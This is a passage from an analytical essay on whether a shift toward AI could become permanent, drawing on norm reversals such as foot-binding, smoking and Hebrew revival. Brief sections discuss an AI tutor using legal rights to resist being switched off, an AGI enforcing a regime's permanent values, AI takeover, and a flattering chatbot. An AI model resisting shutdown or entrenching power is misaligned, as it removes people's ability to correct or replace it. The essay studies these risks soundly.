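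The objection test deserves the most weight, because people who can still object can correct a mistake that the other tests missed. It fails only when people don't know there is anything to object to, as in the version with hidden promotion. It also shouldn't give the losers a veto. British aristocrats could block most laws in the House of Lords until 1911, and few people now wish they had kept that power. Barnett has particular reason to care about this test, because his comfortable future depends on the property rights that the land norm would weaken.

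Faggella could answer that digital minds could also lose. If the households win their case and the government switches off digital minds that are already running, those minds would lose far more than a household that loses its garden, assuming they can feel anything. To pass the objection test, the government would have to give them a say as well. With millions of digital minds per acre, giving each one a vote would end human control at the first election.

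## Learning from norms that were reversed and norms that were not

A community that comes to see a change as a loss still has to undo it. In the model of parents and tutors, ending the original incentive was often not enough. Past attempts to reverse norms show what else people have needed. Chinese families stopped binding their daughters' feet, millions of smokers quit even though a rich industry was selling them cigarettes, and Jewish settlers in Palestine brought Hebrew back into daily use. Governments have had far less success in persuading people to have more children.

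### When the incentive ends and the habit stays

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) give a small example in *A Fine is a Price*, a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over twenty weeks in 1998. When parents came after the four o'clock closing time, a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks, six randomly selected centres began fining parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for being ten or more minutes late. The fine was less than a babysitter earned in an hour. Twelve weeks later, the centres cancelled it without explanation.

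| Late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled under the fine and stayed high after the fine ended. A popular explanation is that parents used to feel guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and that the fine made them feel they were paying for a service. Gneezy and Rustichini first offered a different explanation. The contract didn't specify what would happen to parents who were often late, so they may have feared something serious, such as losing the child's place. On this account, parents learned from the fine that the worst consequence was small, and they still knew this after it was removed.

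The two explanations suggest different remedies. Guilt might return if the teachers explained how the delays affected them. If parents had instead learned that lateness had only mild consequences, they would need a reason to expect worse ones. The centres tried neither remedy. Gneezy and Rustichini also stopped counting four weeks after the fine ended, so nobody knows how long the lateness lasted.

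The effect may not be general. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described similar situations to online participants, who expected to be late less often if there was a fine. Their initial results also showed no sign that a fine changed how people judged lateness morally. But these participants only imagined a fine, while the Haifa study recorded what parents did when they faced one for three months.

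A school that cancelled its AI tutor might have the same problem as the day-care centres. Parents would have learned that their children could pass exams without a human tutor, and they wouldn't forget it when the contract ended.

Low fertility is a much larger case. In the 1970s Singapore's government urged families to stop at two children and penalised those who had more. Fertility was already falling, and within a few years it was below about 2.1 children per woman, the average that keeps a population stable. In 1987 the government began to reward larger families instead. Fertility rose from about 1.4 in 1986 to nearly 2 in 1988, a lucky year for births in the Chinese calendar, but then fell again and is now below 1.

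Other governments have also struggled to raise birth rates. South Korea has spent well over $200 billion on the effort since 2006, yet fertility fell from about 1.1 children per woman to 0.72 in 2023, before partly recovering. In the 1980s Sweden made it easier for parents to keep their full leave benefits if they had another child soon. Fertility reached 2.1 in 1990 but fell to 1.5 by the end of the decade. A recession contributed to the fall, and some couples had probably had their children earlier without having more of them.

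Researchers disagree about why incentives do so little. The demographer Wolfgang Lutz and colleagues suggested in 2006 that people who grow up among small families come to want small families, which would be a form of hysteresis. Others blame expensive housing and long working hours, which a cash bonus hardly changes. Birth rates might also have fallen further without the payments. Low fertility is not always permanent. American fertility rose from a little over 2 children per woman in the 1930s to about 3.7 in 1957 without any government planning it.

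### Leaving a practice together

For about a thousand years, many Chinese mothers folded their young daughters' toes under the foot and bandaged them tightly, which caused years of pain and sometimes death. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie, 1996) argues that foot-binding lasted because parents thought a girl with natural feet could not marry well. Even a family that disliked the practice had a reason to continue, because stopping alone would put its daughter's future at risk. China's Manchu rulers tried to abolish foot-binding in 1665 and again in 1847. Both attempts failed, since the threat of punishment didn't make it easier for a girl with natural feet to marry.

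In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The pledge about sons meant that the daughters would have men to marry. Chinese reformers adopted the idea, and a society they founded in 1897 grew to 300,000 members. Campaigners also explained the harm of foot-binding and pointed out that no other country bound girls' feet.

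Mackie shows why a pledge and a campaign work better together. Suppose a district has 100 families, and 30 of them would be better off giving up foot-binding as a group, even though their children would have fewer people to marry. The other families will follow only once 40 have stopped. A pledge among 30 families protects those families but doesn't change the district. If the campaign then persuades people that natural feet are healthier, the number needed might fall to 25, so the 30 families who have pledged are enough and everyone else follows.

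This would explain why the practice ended so fast. Mackie reports that in Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share with bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919. These figures presumably describe successive groups of girls, since most older women could not get their natural feet back.

Other researchers think cheap cloth mattered more than pledges. CNN (2017) reports that the anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates interviewed nearly 1,800 elderly women in rural China. They concluded that foot-binding kept girls sitting still at spinning and other handwork, and that it declined when factory-made cloth destroyed the value of that work. In *Economic correlates of footbinding*, Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips (2018) analysed interviews with about 7,500 women from twelve inland provinces. Women who had made goods for sale in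 girlhood had about 1.6 times the odds of having had bound feet, compared with women who had not. Women who had heard of a ban in girlhood were just as likely to have had their feet bound as women who had not.

The second finding counts against bans more than against pledge societies, which the interviews did not cover. But Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips also raise a serious problem for Mackie's account. They report that footbinding made little difference to how well most women married, and that it died out while women still believed it helped them marry well. If that belief had sustained footbinding, the practice should have lasted as long as the belief did.

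The economic explanation has weaknesses too. In data from eleven of the provinces, the link with paid handwork was no longer clear after a statistical check, and girls with bound feet did not spin more each day than other girls. Having a mother with bound feet mattered far more, raising the odds that a girl's feet were bound about sixfold. In the coastal cities, bans, campaigns and factories arrived at around the same time, and nobody surveyed the women there. Pledges may have ended footbinding in some places and cheap cloth in others.

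The pledge has also worked at least once outside China. Mackie later learned that villagers in Senegal who had not heard of his theory had invented the same technique to end female genital cutting. He reports that it succeeded in the village of Malicounda and spread to others nearby.

Mackie also describes a "belief trap", a belief that people can't correct because testing it would be too risky. Parents who think a daughter with unbound feet will never marry are unlikely to test that on their own daughter. Likewise, a father who thinks his son will fail without an AI tutor won't take the tutor away in an exam year. He can learn from how other children do, but only if some of them still study without one.

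### How large a committed minority needs to be

Members of a pledge society refuse to follow the majority. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tested how many such people it takes to overturn a convention. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly matched partners saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on a single name.

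The researchers then added confederates who kept using a different name whatever their partners did. In the five groups where confederates made up less than a quarter of the members, an average of only 6 per cent of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25 to 31 per cent, at least 72 per cent were. The largest minority to fail was 21 per cent. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the minority that failed.

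In the earlier model, a norm with no advantage of its own spreads only if more than half of parents hold it. A quarter was enough here because the confederates never changed their minds.

Centola and colleagues warn that 25 per cent is not a universal figure. In their model, for example, the threshold is lower when people remember fewer past encounters. They also acknowledge that people are often emotionally attached to what they do. When they simulated people with a bias towards the old convention, the minority needed to overturn it was only slightly larger, but a preference for one name over another is a poor stand-in for a parent's hopes for a child.

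Other features of the experiment made change easy. Switching only required typing another word, and nobody had lost the skill of using the new name. No committed group defended the old one. A campaign for human tutors would have to persuade parents to pay more, find teachers who still knew how to do the work, and compete with companies that wanted to keep their customers.

Groups other than reformers could also use this result. Centola and colleagues note that governments and organisations can plant people in online communities to shift opinion, and give the example of paid commenters in China. A company that wanted parents to prefer AI tutors could do the same.

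### Overcoming an industry's opposition

Smoking shows that people can reverse a habit even when a powerful industry profits from it. In 1965 about 42 per cent of American adults smoked, and by 2022 fewer than 12 per cent did. Researchers published strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in 1950. Cigarette companies questioned the evidence in a public statement in 1954 and encouraged doubt for decades. The US Surgeon General's report of 1964 officially backed the link. Congress banned cigarette advertisements on television and radio from 1971, and governments raised taxes and restricted smoking in shared spaces. In 1998 the largest companies agreed to limit their marketing and to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years.

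The decline in smoking took more than half a century, and researchers still debate how much each measure contributed, because many overlapped. Evidence about second-hand smoke probably helped, because it gave non-smokers their own reason to object. Governments restricted how tobacco companies could spend their money, but the companies remained profitable. They raised prices, sold to growing markets abroad and invested in vaping products.

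Smoking was easier to reverse than some forms of reliance on AI would be. Even when smoking was most common, most American adults didn't smoke, so a smoker who wanted to quit could see how other people managed. In surveys, most smokers also say they want to quit. And a smoker who quits doesn't have to find someone to take over a task, whereas a pupil who gives up an AI tutor may still need help with fractions.

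Campaigns like the one against smoking also bear on whether people can steer culture. In *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, Richerson, Boyd and Efferson distinguish deliberate forces in cultural change from blind ones. Polynesian explorers with better boats were more likely to survive long voyages and pass on their designs, so selection favoured those designs without anyone choosing the outcome. People also change culture deliberately when they invent things, decide whom to copy and argue about laws. Richerson and colleagues consider these deliberate forces quite important compared with chance and natural selection, and want governments to use these forces to prevent the damage that blind selection would otherwise do.

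Richerson and colleagues describe political change as a vote in which some people count for more than others. Suppose 100 people are deciding whether to limit AI tutoring in schools, and each opponent has three times as much influence as a supporter. Sixty supporters would lose, because the 40 opponents would count as 120. Supporters would need more than 75 people to win. Support could therefore rise from 50 to 75 per cent without changing the law, and one more convert would then change it. Richerson and colleagues explain the sudden arrival of gay marriage in this way. They also think that the power of the fossil fuel industry explains why governments do less about climate change than most citizens want.

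They add that choosing whom to persuade involves a trade-off. A policy aimed at people already inclined to change gets quick results, but the most resistant people remain and may not follow. If the policy wins over resistant people instead, fewer change at first, but the rest copy them more readily.

The argument gives stronger support to the claim that people can steer culture than to the claim that they will. Richerson and colleagues acknowledge that deliberate choices can be short-sighted. The school in the invented example deliberately bought its AI tutor, without anyone choosing the norm that followed. People can also credit deliberate policy with changes that would have happened anyway. Richerson and colleagues call China's one-child policy unnecessary because birth rates there were already well into their decline. They do not measure how strong the two kinds of force are in general.

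### Rebuilding a practice that has disappeared

For about 1,700 years, hardly anyone spoke Hebrew as a first language, though Jews went on using it for prayer, scholarship and letters. Eliezer Ben-Yehuda, who moved to Jerusalem in 1881, decided to speak only Hebrew at home, and his son became one of its first native speakers in modern times. Teachers in the new farming settlements began teaching in Hebrew, and children took the language home. By the end of the First World War, about 40 per cent of Jews in Palestine used it as their main language. In 1922 the British authorities made it an official language, alongside English and Arabic.

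Historians disagree about how much of this Ben-Yehuda achieved. The schools reached far more children than he could, and immigrants from many countries needed a common language. Some linguists deny that it was a true revival, because modern Hebrew owes so much to Yiddish and the other languages its first speakers grew up with. Hebrew activists also harassed people who spoke Yiddish in public.

The Irish state has supported the Irish language since independence in 1922 and requires most schools to teach it, but has not restored it to widespread everyday use. In the 2022 census, nearly 1.9 million people said they could speak Irish, but only about 72,000 spoke it every day outside education. Almost everyone already shared English, so learning Irish didn't help people talk to their neighbours as learning Hebrew did in Palestine.

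Human tutoring could disappear from a town and still return if books, experienced teachers and a few working schools survived elsewhere. But parents would also need a reason to use it. If AI tutors already met their needs, parents might feel about human tutoring as many Irish people feel about the Irish language, which they are fond of but seldom speak.

### What made reversal easier

These cases point to five conditions that favour reversal.

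Before people reverse a norm, they have to recognise that it causes harm and that the harm is avoidable. Foot-binding was painful from the first day, yet families accepted the pain as normal until campaigners told them that girls elsewhere grew up without bound feet. The harm from low fertility is harder to see because it comes decades later and is spread across everyone, and some people don't consider it harm.

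For a norm to be reversed, an alternative also has to survive somewhere. Smokers had non-smoking neighbours, and the first Hebrew teachers had a large written literature. Without a surviving alternative, people can't check whether the old way was better or learn how to do it.

People need to abandon a norm together when doing so alone would put them at a disadvantage. The marriage pledge was meant to help them do this, and Hebrew-speaking schools gave children other children to speak Hebrew with. Coordination matters less for smoking, because a person can quit even if others don't.

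Reversing a norm also takes someone with the power to act and a method that fits the problem. Legislatures could restrict cigarette advertising, but the Manchu rulers failed to end foot-binding even though they ruled an empire.

Finally, a norm is easier to reverse when the practice behind it stops being profitable. Cheap cloth may have ended foot-binding in villages that the campaigners never reached. But this condition isn't necessary, since smoking declined while cigarette companies stayed rich. Nor is it sufficient, since parents in Haifa kept collecting their children late from day care after the centres dropped the fine for lateness.

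This list deserves some suspicion because the cases were chosen to illustrate different obstacles, after their outcomes were known. With five cases and five conditions, it is easy to find a pattern that fits. Successful reversals also have more admirers to write about them than failed ones do. A fairer test would take every language-revival campaign that began between 1850 and 1950, score each on these conditions using only what was known at the start, and then check which succeeded.

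None of the five cases involved a product that kept improving while people tried to give it up. The table gives rough judgements of how the conditions apply to AI-favouring preferences at each of the four levels.

| | Tastes, such as liking AI songs | Habits, such as relying on an AI tutor | Norms, such as seeing human tutors as second best | Beliefs, such as thinking AI systems should replace people |
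|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Visible harm** | Slight for most listeners | Isolation may show early, but lost skills show late | Hard to see for people who hold the norm | Disputed, since believers see reversal as the harm |
| **Surviving alternatives** | Plentiful human music | Good only while people still train as tutors | Good while some respected parents prefer human tutors | Good, since most people still doubt that AI is conscious |
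| **Coordinated exit** | Rarely needed | Needed where schools or employers expect AI use | Needed, because a lone dissenter loses status | Helpful where colleagues share the belief |
| **People with power to act** | Listeners and streaming services | Schools, employers and governments | Parents and teachers whom others admire | Individuals, but legislatures if AI systems gain legal rights |
| **Removal of the profit** | Possible in part, by refusing to pay for fake plays | Difficult while AI is much cheaper | Helpful, but the norm may outlast the profit | Of limited use, since many believers gain no money |

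## Finding what could make a shift toward AI permanent

Several researchers argue that AI could permanently take away advantages that help people reverse a change. Smokers who quit, for example, knew that cigarettes harmed them, had seen other people live without them and needed nobody's permission. Losing advantages like these would result in lock-in, a state in which people can no longer change their values or institutions in practice, even if they want to.

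### Preferences that hide the loss

Sahoo calls the worry described earlier, that a culture which changes what people want also changes the standard by which they would object, the "reflexivity problem". Sahoo concludes that public consultations, boycotts and elections are not enough to correct the problem, because they depend on people feeling that something is wrong. For example, parents who think human tutors are second best will not vote for a council that promises more of them.

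The change would be permanent only if AI altered the standards by which nearly everyone judges it. People can want something without approving of it. Nicotine, for example, changes what smokers want, yet most of them say they would like to quit. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, some people wanted an AI system more while enjoying it less, so they still had reason to complain about it.

People who remember the older norms, or who have just arrived from a country without AI tutors, can also still compare the old way with the new. Books and films would preserve some memory of the old way, although people can enjoy Jane Austen's novels without wanting to live as her characters did.

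Sahoo's main evidence is social media, whose recommendation algorithms are said to have radicalised political debate and eroded trust in institutions within a decade. But parents complained, legislators held hearings, and in December 2025 Australia barred children under 16 from having accounts on major platforms. The example is therefore better evidence that algorithms can change a culture quickly than that nobody will notice the change. The reflexivity problem is more likely to delay a response than to prevent one, especially if the loss is mild and most people share it.

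### Skills and institutions that people would have to rebuild

People who notice a loss after switching to AI may no longer know how to switch back. Suppose a city has 200 good mathematics tutors when its schools switch to AI. After that, nobody trains as a tutor, and 5 per cent of the remaining tutors retire or leave each year. If the schools later return to human tutors, the number of tutors can double every three years, because those who remain can train new ones.

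| Years without training | Tutors left | Years to get back to 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 | 2 |
| 30 | 43 | 7 |
| 60 | 9 | 13 |

Sixty years of neglect delays the return by only thirteen years if a few tutors are left. If none are left, the city has to start from books, recordings or tutors from elsewhere. It could also ask the AI tutor to train people, much as Go players learned from AlphaGo.

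The harder problem is keeping services running during the years of rebuilding. A city can manage with too few tutors for seven years, but a hospital cannot stop diagnosing patients while it trains doctors to work without AI. It would have to pay for the AI system and the trainees at the same time. It would also need senior doctors who could judge the trainees' work, and a health service willing to accept more mistakes at first. Lost skills would therefore make a change permanent mainly where nobody was willing or able to pay for both the AI and the training.

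### Too little power to insist

People might notice the loss and know how to reverse it, but have no way to make anyone act. Boycotts, like strikes, work only if companies need the people who take part. If households buy 60 per cent of what a company sells and a third of them boycott it, the company loses 20 per cent of its sales. If households buy only 5 per cent, because most of the company's customers are other automated companies, it loses less than 2 per cent from the same boycott.

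People would still have votes, but a government that no longer needed its citizens as workers or taxpayers would have less reason to respect them. Davidson accepts this danger in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* and thinks it would leave power with a small number of owners, executives and officials. He does not see why they would lose it too if AI systems were aligned.

If he is right, most people could not reverse the change, but those few could whenever they chose, which is only slightly reassuring. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for Forethought, raises the worry that people who seize great power are unusually likely to be cruel or narcissistic. MacAskill adds that a dictator never has to answer opposing arguments, and so has less reason to reconsider.

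### Chatbots that repeat their users' beliefs

Opinions could also become less diverse by accident. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest that language models learn beliefs from people, repeat them back with more confidence, and then learn the strengthened beliefs. The paper defines "lock-in" as one set of ideas becoming dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade.

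In one mathematical model, a group of people tries to estimate an unknown number, such as how many marks an AI tutor adds to the average exam result. Each person keeps making imperfect measurements and talks only to a chatbot, which combines everybody's estimates and reports the result. People treat the chatbot's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it, so they count their own evidence twice and become too confident. The chatbot then learns from their overconfident estimates and passes the overconfidence back to the group.

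Let λ₁ be how far the chatbot trusts each person and λ₂ how far each person trusts the chatbot. A trust of 0.1 means treating the other's belief as a tenth as certain as it claims to be. With N − 1 people and one chatbot, the group is sure never to settle on the true number if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

Suppose there are 100 people. If both kinds of trust are 0.09, the product is 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81. An early guess keeps 81 per cent of its original weight after one round trip, 66 per cent after two and 53 per cent after three, so new measurements eventually outweigh it. If both are 0.11, the product is 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21. The guess then grows to 1.21 times its original weight after one round trip, 1.46 times after two and 1.77 times after three, and new measurements can't outweigh it.

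The proof does not show that the error would be large. If the early measurements are unbiased, a group of 100 might miss the true number by very little. The same equations imply that the group can recover. After twenty round trips at a trust of 0.11, an early guess has about 45 times its original weight. If both kinds of trust then fall to 0.05, three more round trips bring it below its original weight. The false belief therefore lasts only while trust stays high, provided people keep making their own measurements.

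Qiu and colleagues then simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. They gave them opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline will benefit future generations. Over 200 rounds, the simulated people consulted an "authority" whose only information was the group's beliefs. On every topic, opinion converged near one extreme. But because the same model played every part and the simulated people received no new evidence from the world, their agreement is a poor guide to how real people would behave.

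The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Variety fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The clearer result is that, on the main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards on each of the three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. Other influences usually change gradually, so sudden turns on those dates suggest that the new versions contributed.

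When they followed the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures pointed to less variety after a switch, but only two of the results were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why variety fell. A new version might have attracted different questions, for example. The data also cover only what people wrote about, and someone who asks a chatbot about fewer topics may hold the same opinions as before. Nobody tested whether variety returned when people stopped using the chatbot, which is the most important test for a claim of lock-in.

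### Legal rights for AI systems

An AI system with legal rights might be able to resist a reversal in its own name. If a council tried to replace the AI tutor with people, the tutor could use its savings to hire lawyers and argue that switching it off was unlawful.

A government would first have to grant AI systems those rights. Davidson doubts that competition would push governments to grant them, because someone who wants to get rich can have AI systems invest for them without letting the systems own anything. He thinks people might instead grant AI systems property out of sympathy. The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives that some support, since people who talked to a warm model became more inclined to believe that AI is conscious.

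US law has so far moved in the opposite direction. In 2022, Idaho passed the first state law denying personhood to AI. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) recounts that the law's sponsor warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The law, codified in Idaho as *Personhood Status* (2023), also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and the environment. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's government bodies may not grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, according to *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws.

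In April 2026, Tennessee became the fourth state to exclude AI from legal personhood. Its bill excludes AI, software and machines from the legal meaning of "person". FastDemocracy, a website that tracks legislation, lists a vote of 93 to 2 for the bill. In the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs* (2026), the sponsors pointed to chatbots standing for election and robots serving as chief executives.

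Legislators have introduced related bills in twelve states since 2022, according to *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio*. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* describes newer bills that go further and would prevent AI systems from owning property, marrying or holding corporate office. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed its own bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The bill's sponsor said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood*.

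These laws make the legal route to permanence less likely in the near future, but they apply in only four states, home to about one in 25 Americans, and a later legislature can repeal them. They also leave a gap, since Idaho's law preserves the legal personhood of companies, which can own property and go to court. If a company's owners let an AI system make every decision, the system can use the company's rights without having any of its own. Banning AI systems from holding corporate office would narrow this gap, although a human executive could still approve whatever the system proposed.

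The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that the laws might permanently deny rights to AI systems that deserve them. None of the laws and bills it covers has an expiry date or requires legislators to consider new scientific evidence. It compares them with a 1996 American law against using certain public health funds to promote gun control. That law did not ban research on gun violence, but funding for such research fell by 96 per cent and stayed low for 24 years. Laws that declare AI incapable of consciousness might discourage research in the same way. The Nonhuman Rights Project, a campaign group, has challenged Utah's law in court, and the case was still pending in June 2026.

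Governments can also take rights away. New Jersey let women with enough property vote from 1776 until 1807, when it barred them from voting. The women had too few allies in power to prevent this. Legal rights would therefore protect AI systems from a reversal only if the systems also had money, supporters or control over something people needed.

### Values that advanced AI holds in place

All these obstacles could weaken over time. MacAskill describes how a government might deliberately stop its values from ever changing. He relies on *AGI and Lock-in*, a paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. *AGI and Lock-in* counts something as locked in once its long-term future has become much less uncertain, even if the people in charge could still change it but never will.

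Past rulers died, could not control what the next generation believed and had to rely on officials who interpreted their orders differently. MacAskill explains how a government with no serious rivals might avoid these problems. It could write as detailed a constitution as it likes, train an AGI to understand and enforce it, and give that AGI authority over the AI systems that do the work of police and soldiers. It could also store copies of the AGI in several places in case someone destroys one. As the AGI learns and changes, the government could reload an original copy to check that the newer one still has the same goals.

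A regime could achieve all this in stages. MacAskill imagines leaders who can hold power for ten years and use that time to secure another twenty, then another forty, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of failure falls. If the regime has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in every stage, it has about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten stages, or roughly 10,000 years, and will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk is 10 per cent in the first stage and halves in each later one, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of never falling.

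Nobody knows whether risk would fall like that. Leaders may quarrel, rivals may catch up, and an AGI may have to apply the constitution to situations its drafters never imagined. MacAskill answers that advanced AI would predict threats better, and that new technology would rarely bring surprises once people had discovered most of what there is to discover. *Weak point in "most important century"* names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of its author's own series of essays on how much may depend on this century, and calls the series' main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

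This route is also difficult to reconcile with the argument about growth incentives. Competition makes it hard for anyone to stop a culture from changing, and a government without rivals does not need to put growth first. Competition could still lead people to admire AI systems first, and a dominant government could then write that admiration into its constitution. But a government could equally use the same technology to keep people in charge of AI permanently.

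### Reasons to expect a way back

Davidson argues that people can leave most of this problem until later. Gradual disempowerment would give people years to study what was going wrong, and capable AI systems could help them find solutions. Everyone would also have a strong reason to act if they were all about to lose everything. By contrast, an AI takeover or a coup might succeed before anyone could respond, and powerful opponents would resist any attempt to stop it.

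He adds that the argument depends on AI being mildly misaligned, which may not last. He expects people to set millions of superintelligent AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. He reasons that these systems would either make steady progress or be so badly misaligned that people would face the more familiar danger of AI seeking power. He admits, however, that mild misalignment might persist.

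People may have time to understand a problem and still act too late. Scientists have warned governments about climate change for decades, and emissions are still high. In the model of parents and tutors, a five-year delay in ending the incentive, from 20 years to 25, was enough to make the norm persist after the incentive ended. People would also have to want honest advice, yet in Davidson's own scenario most of them choose AI systems that play down the danger. Waiting also loses information, since nobody in 2050 will be able to survey the parents of 2026. His argument is therefore strongest for harms that become obvious early and weakest for those that reduce people's ability to respond.

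A company can withdraw or retrain a model much faster than a society can educate a new generation. OpenAI removed its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. Some effects on people also fade quickly, including most of the change in opinion in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. However, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o itself, users protested and the company had to bring it back, so attachment can slow a change that is technically easy. Once a developer has let people download a model, as Meta did with Llama 3.1, it cannot recall every copy.

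Retraining may also become harder. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) predicts that models will become harder to steer as they grow more capable, and that past a certain point, reversing their settled preferences will do increasing damage to their other abilities. These are predictions proposed for experiments, not results. Even if they are correct, developers could still withdraw a model and train another from scratch, at much greater expense.

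Communities that refuse to change could preserve the old skills and preferences. The Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people in North America, decide together which technologies to accept, and they still farm with horses. But they depend on the tolerance of outsiders. In 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents in Wisconsin take their children out of school after the eighth grade, which state law had forbidden. A community that avoided AI would need similar exemptions if schools, banks or courts came to require AI, and the community would also need land it could afford to keep.

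### Telling contentment from having no way out

A preference can last because people still endorse it or because they can't act on any other. Suppose 90 per cent of parents in each of two cities like the AI tutor. In one, a school could replace it with human tutors within a year. In the other, there are no human tutors left to hire, the school has signed a fifteen-year contract, and exams are designed for pupils who all have an AI system. A poll would give the same result in both cities, and the difference would show only when someone tried to stop using the AI tutor.

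Researchers can learn even less from people's approval if someone has designed it. MacAskill expects that the subjects of a dictatorship with advanced AI would probably support it sincerely, because their rulers could choose what new AI systems wanted and perhaps one day what children wanted. Such a government would hardly need to watch its citizens. Researchers therefore have to look at what people can do as well as how they feel.

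One sign that a shift toward AI is becoming permanent would be that more attempts to reverse it fail. For example, schools would be losing the choice to use human tutors if the number that have them two years after deciding to hire them fell from 80 in every 100 to 20, while just as many schools kept trying. Another sign would be a growing share of regular users who say they would stop using AI if everyone else did, like the tenant who needs an AI system to reply to letting agents.

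Breakdowns in AI systems would provide evidence of how much people depend on them, without anyone having to arrange an experiment. When an AI tutor fails for a week, schools that can't find people to teach the lessons have to send their pupils home. If more schools close with each breakdown, schools are becoming less able to give up the tutor, whether or not they like it.

Sahoo's selection score, which counts decisions that people can overrule and sometimes do, is harder to interpret, because a falling score might mean only that the AI system makes fewer mistakes. To check, researchers could deliberately put obvious errors in its recommendations. Staff still have control if they spot the errors and correct them, but not if they can no longer recognise them or have no way to change the decision.

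It would be a later warning sign if companies run by AI systems regularly won court cases against laws that most voters supported, or if legislatures abolished exemptions for people who avoid AI.

A fall in the number of schools that try to leave their AI tutor could mean that schools are satisfied or that they have given up trying. Researchers could distinguish between the two by offering a random sample of schools qualified human tutors for several years at the same price as the AI tutor, and covering any penalty for breaking the contract. If few schools accepted, most of them probably preferred the AI tutor. If many accepted, the cost of leaving had been keeping them with it.

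## Choosing measures to slow or reverse the shift

If most schools accepted that offer, the government would know that price and contracts had been keeping them with the AI tutor, and it could start by addressing those. Other causes would need different remedies. Kulveit and colleagues group the remedies they propose into measuring how much influence people have lost, limiting AI systems' influence, strengthening people's influence, and researching how a whole civilisation of people and AI systems could keep serving human interests. They think the rest ultimately depends on that research, and that nobody yet has a compelling picture of what such a civilisation would look like.

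"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes limits on AI that include human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue, restrictions on what AI systems may own, and norms that favour human control. Each limit means forgoing some of the value AI could provide, and the more value is forgone, the more a company gains by getting round the limit. The paper therefore predicts that these limits will mostly be stopgaps.

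A temporary measure could still determine whether the norm lasts. In the model of parents and tutors, five extra years of the incentive were enough to make the norm last, so slowing its spread by a few years could keep it below its tipping point until the incentive ended.

### Making the shift less profitable

When AI is much cheaper than human labour, a tax on it has more effect through what the government buys with the revenue than through the higher price. Suppose an hour with an AI tutor costs a school £2 and an hour with a human tutor costs £30. A 100 per cent tax would raise the price of the AI tutor to £4, and hardly any school would switch to human tutors as a result. But the tax on fifteen hours of AI tutoring would pay for one hour of human tutoring.

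Companies could avoid the tax by including the tutor free with a textbook subscription. The tax would also fall on families who previously could not afford a tutor. Kulveit and colleagues add that relying on such taxes would make the state less dependent on its citizens.

Liability instead penalises companies for the harm they cause. In the earlier example of two companion apps, the one that kept its user talking earned about 130 more per customer. Suppose that figure is in dollars and the customers are children in California. A state law signed in September 2026 lets public prosecutors seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. If the app's design broke that law, the expected penalty would exceed the extra $130 once the chance of paying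 $5,000 per child rose above 2.6 per cent.

China's fines are much smaller. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada yeni tehlike*, a Turkish newspaper report that draws on Bloomberg, puts them at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (about $29,500) for serious harm to users' lives or health. The more engaging app would earn back the largest fine from about 230 customers. But Chinese regulators can also stop an app from taking new users or close it, which is a far more serious threat.

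Legislators can also restrict the designs that keep people using a product. According to California Legislature documents, an early version of the state's first companion chatbot bill would have banned reward systems that encourage addictive use, including rewards that arrive at unpredictable intervals, like slot machine winnings. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, objected that the ban would restrict speech and that chatbot addiction was not clearly serious enough to justify restricting all users, including adults. *Companion chatbots* (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025) records this objection and opposition from business groups. Legislators narrowed the bill and removed a requirement for outside audits, and the final law does not ban such rewards.

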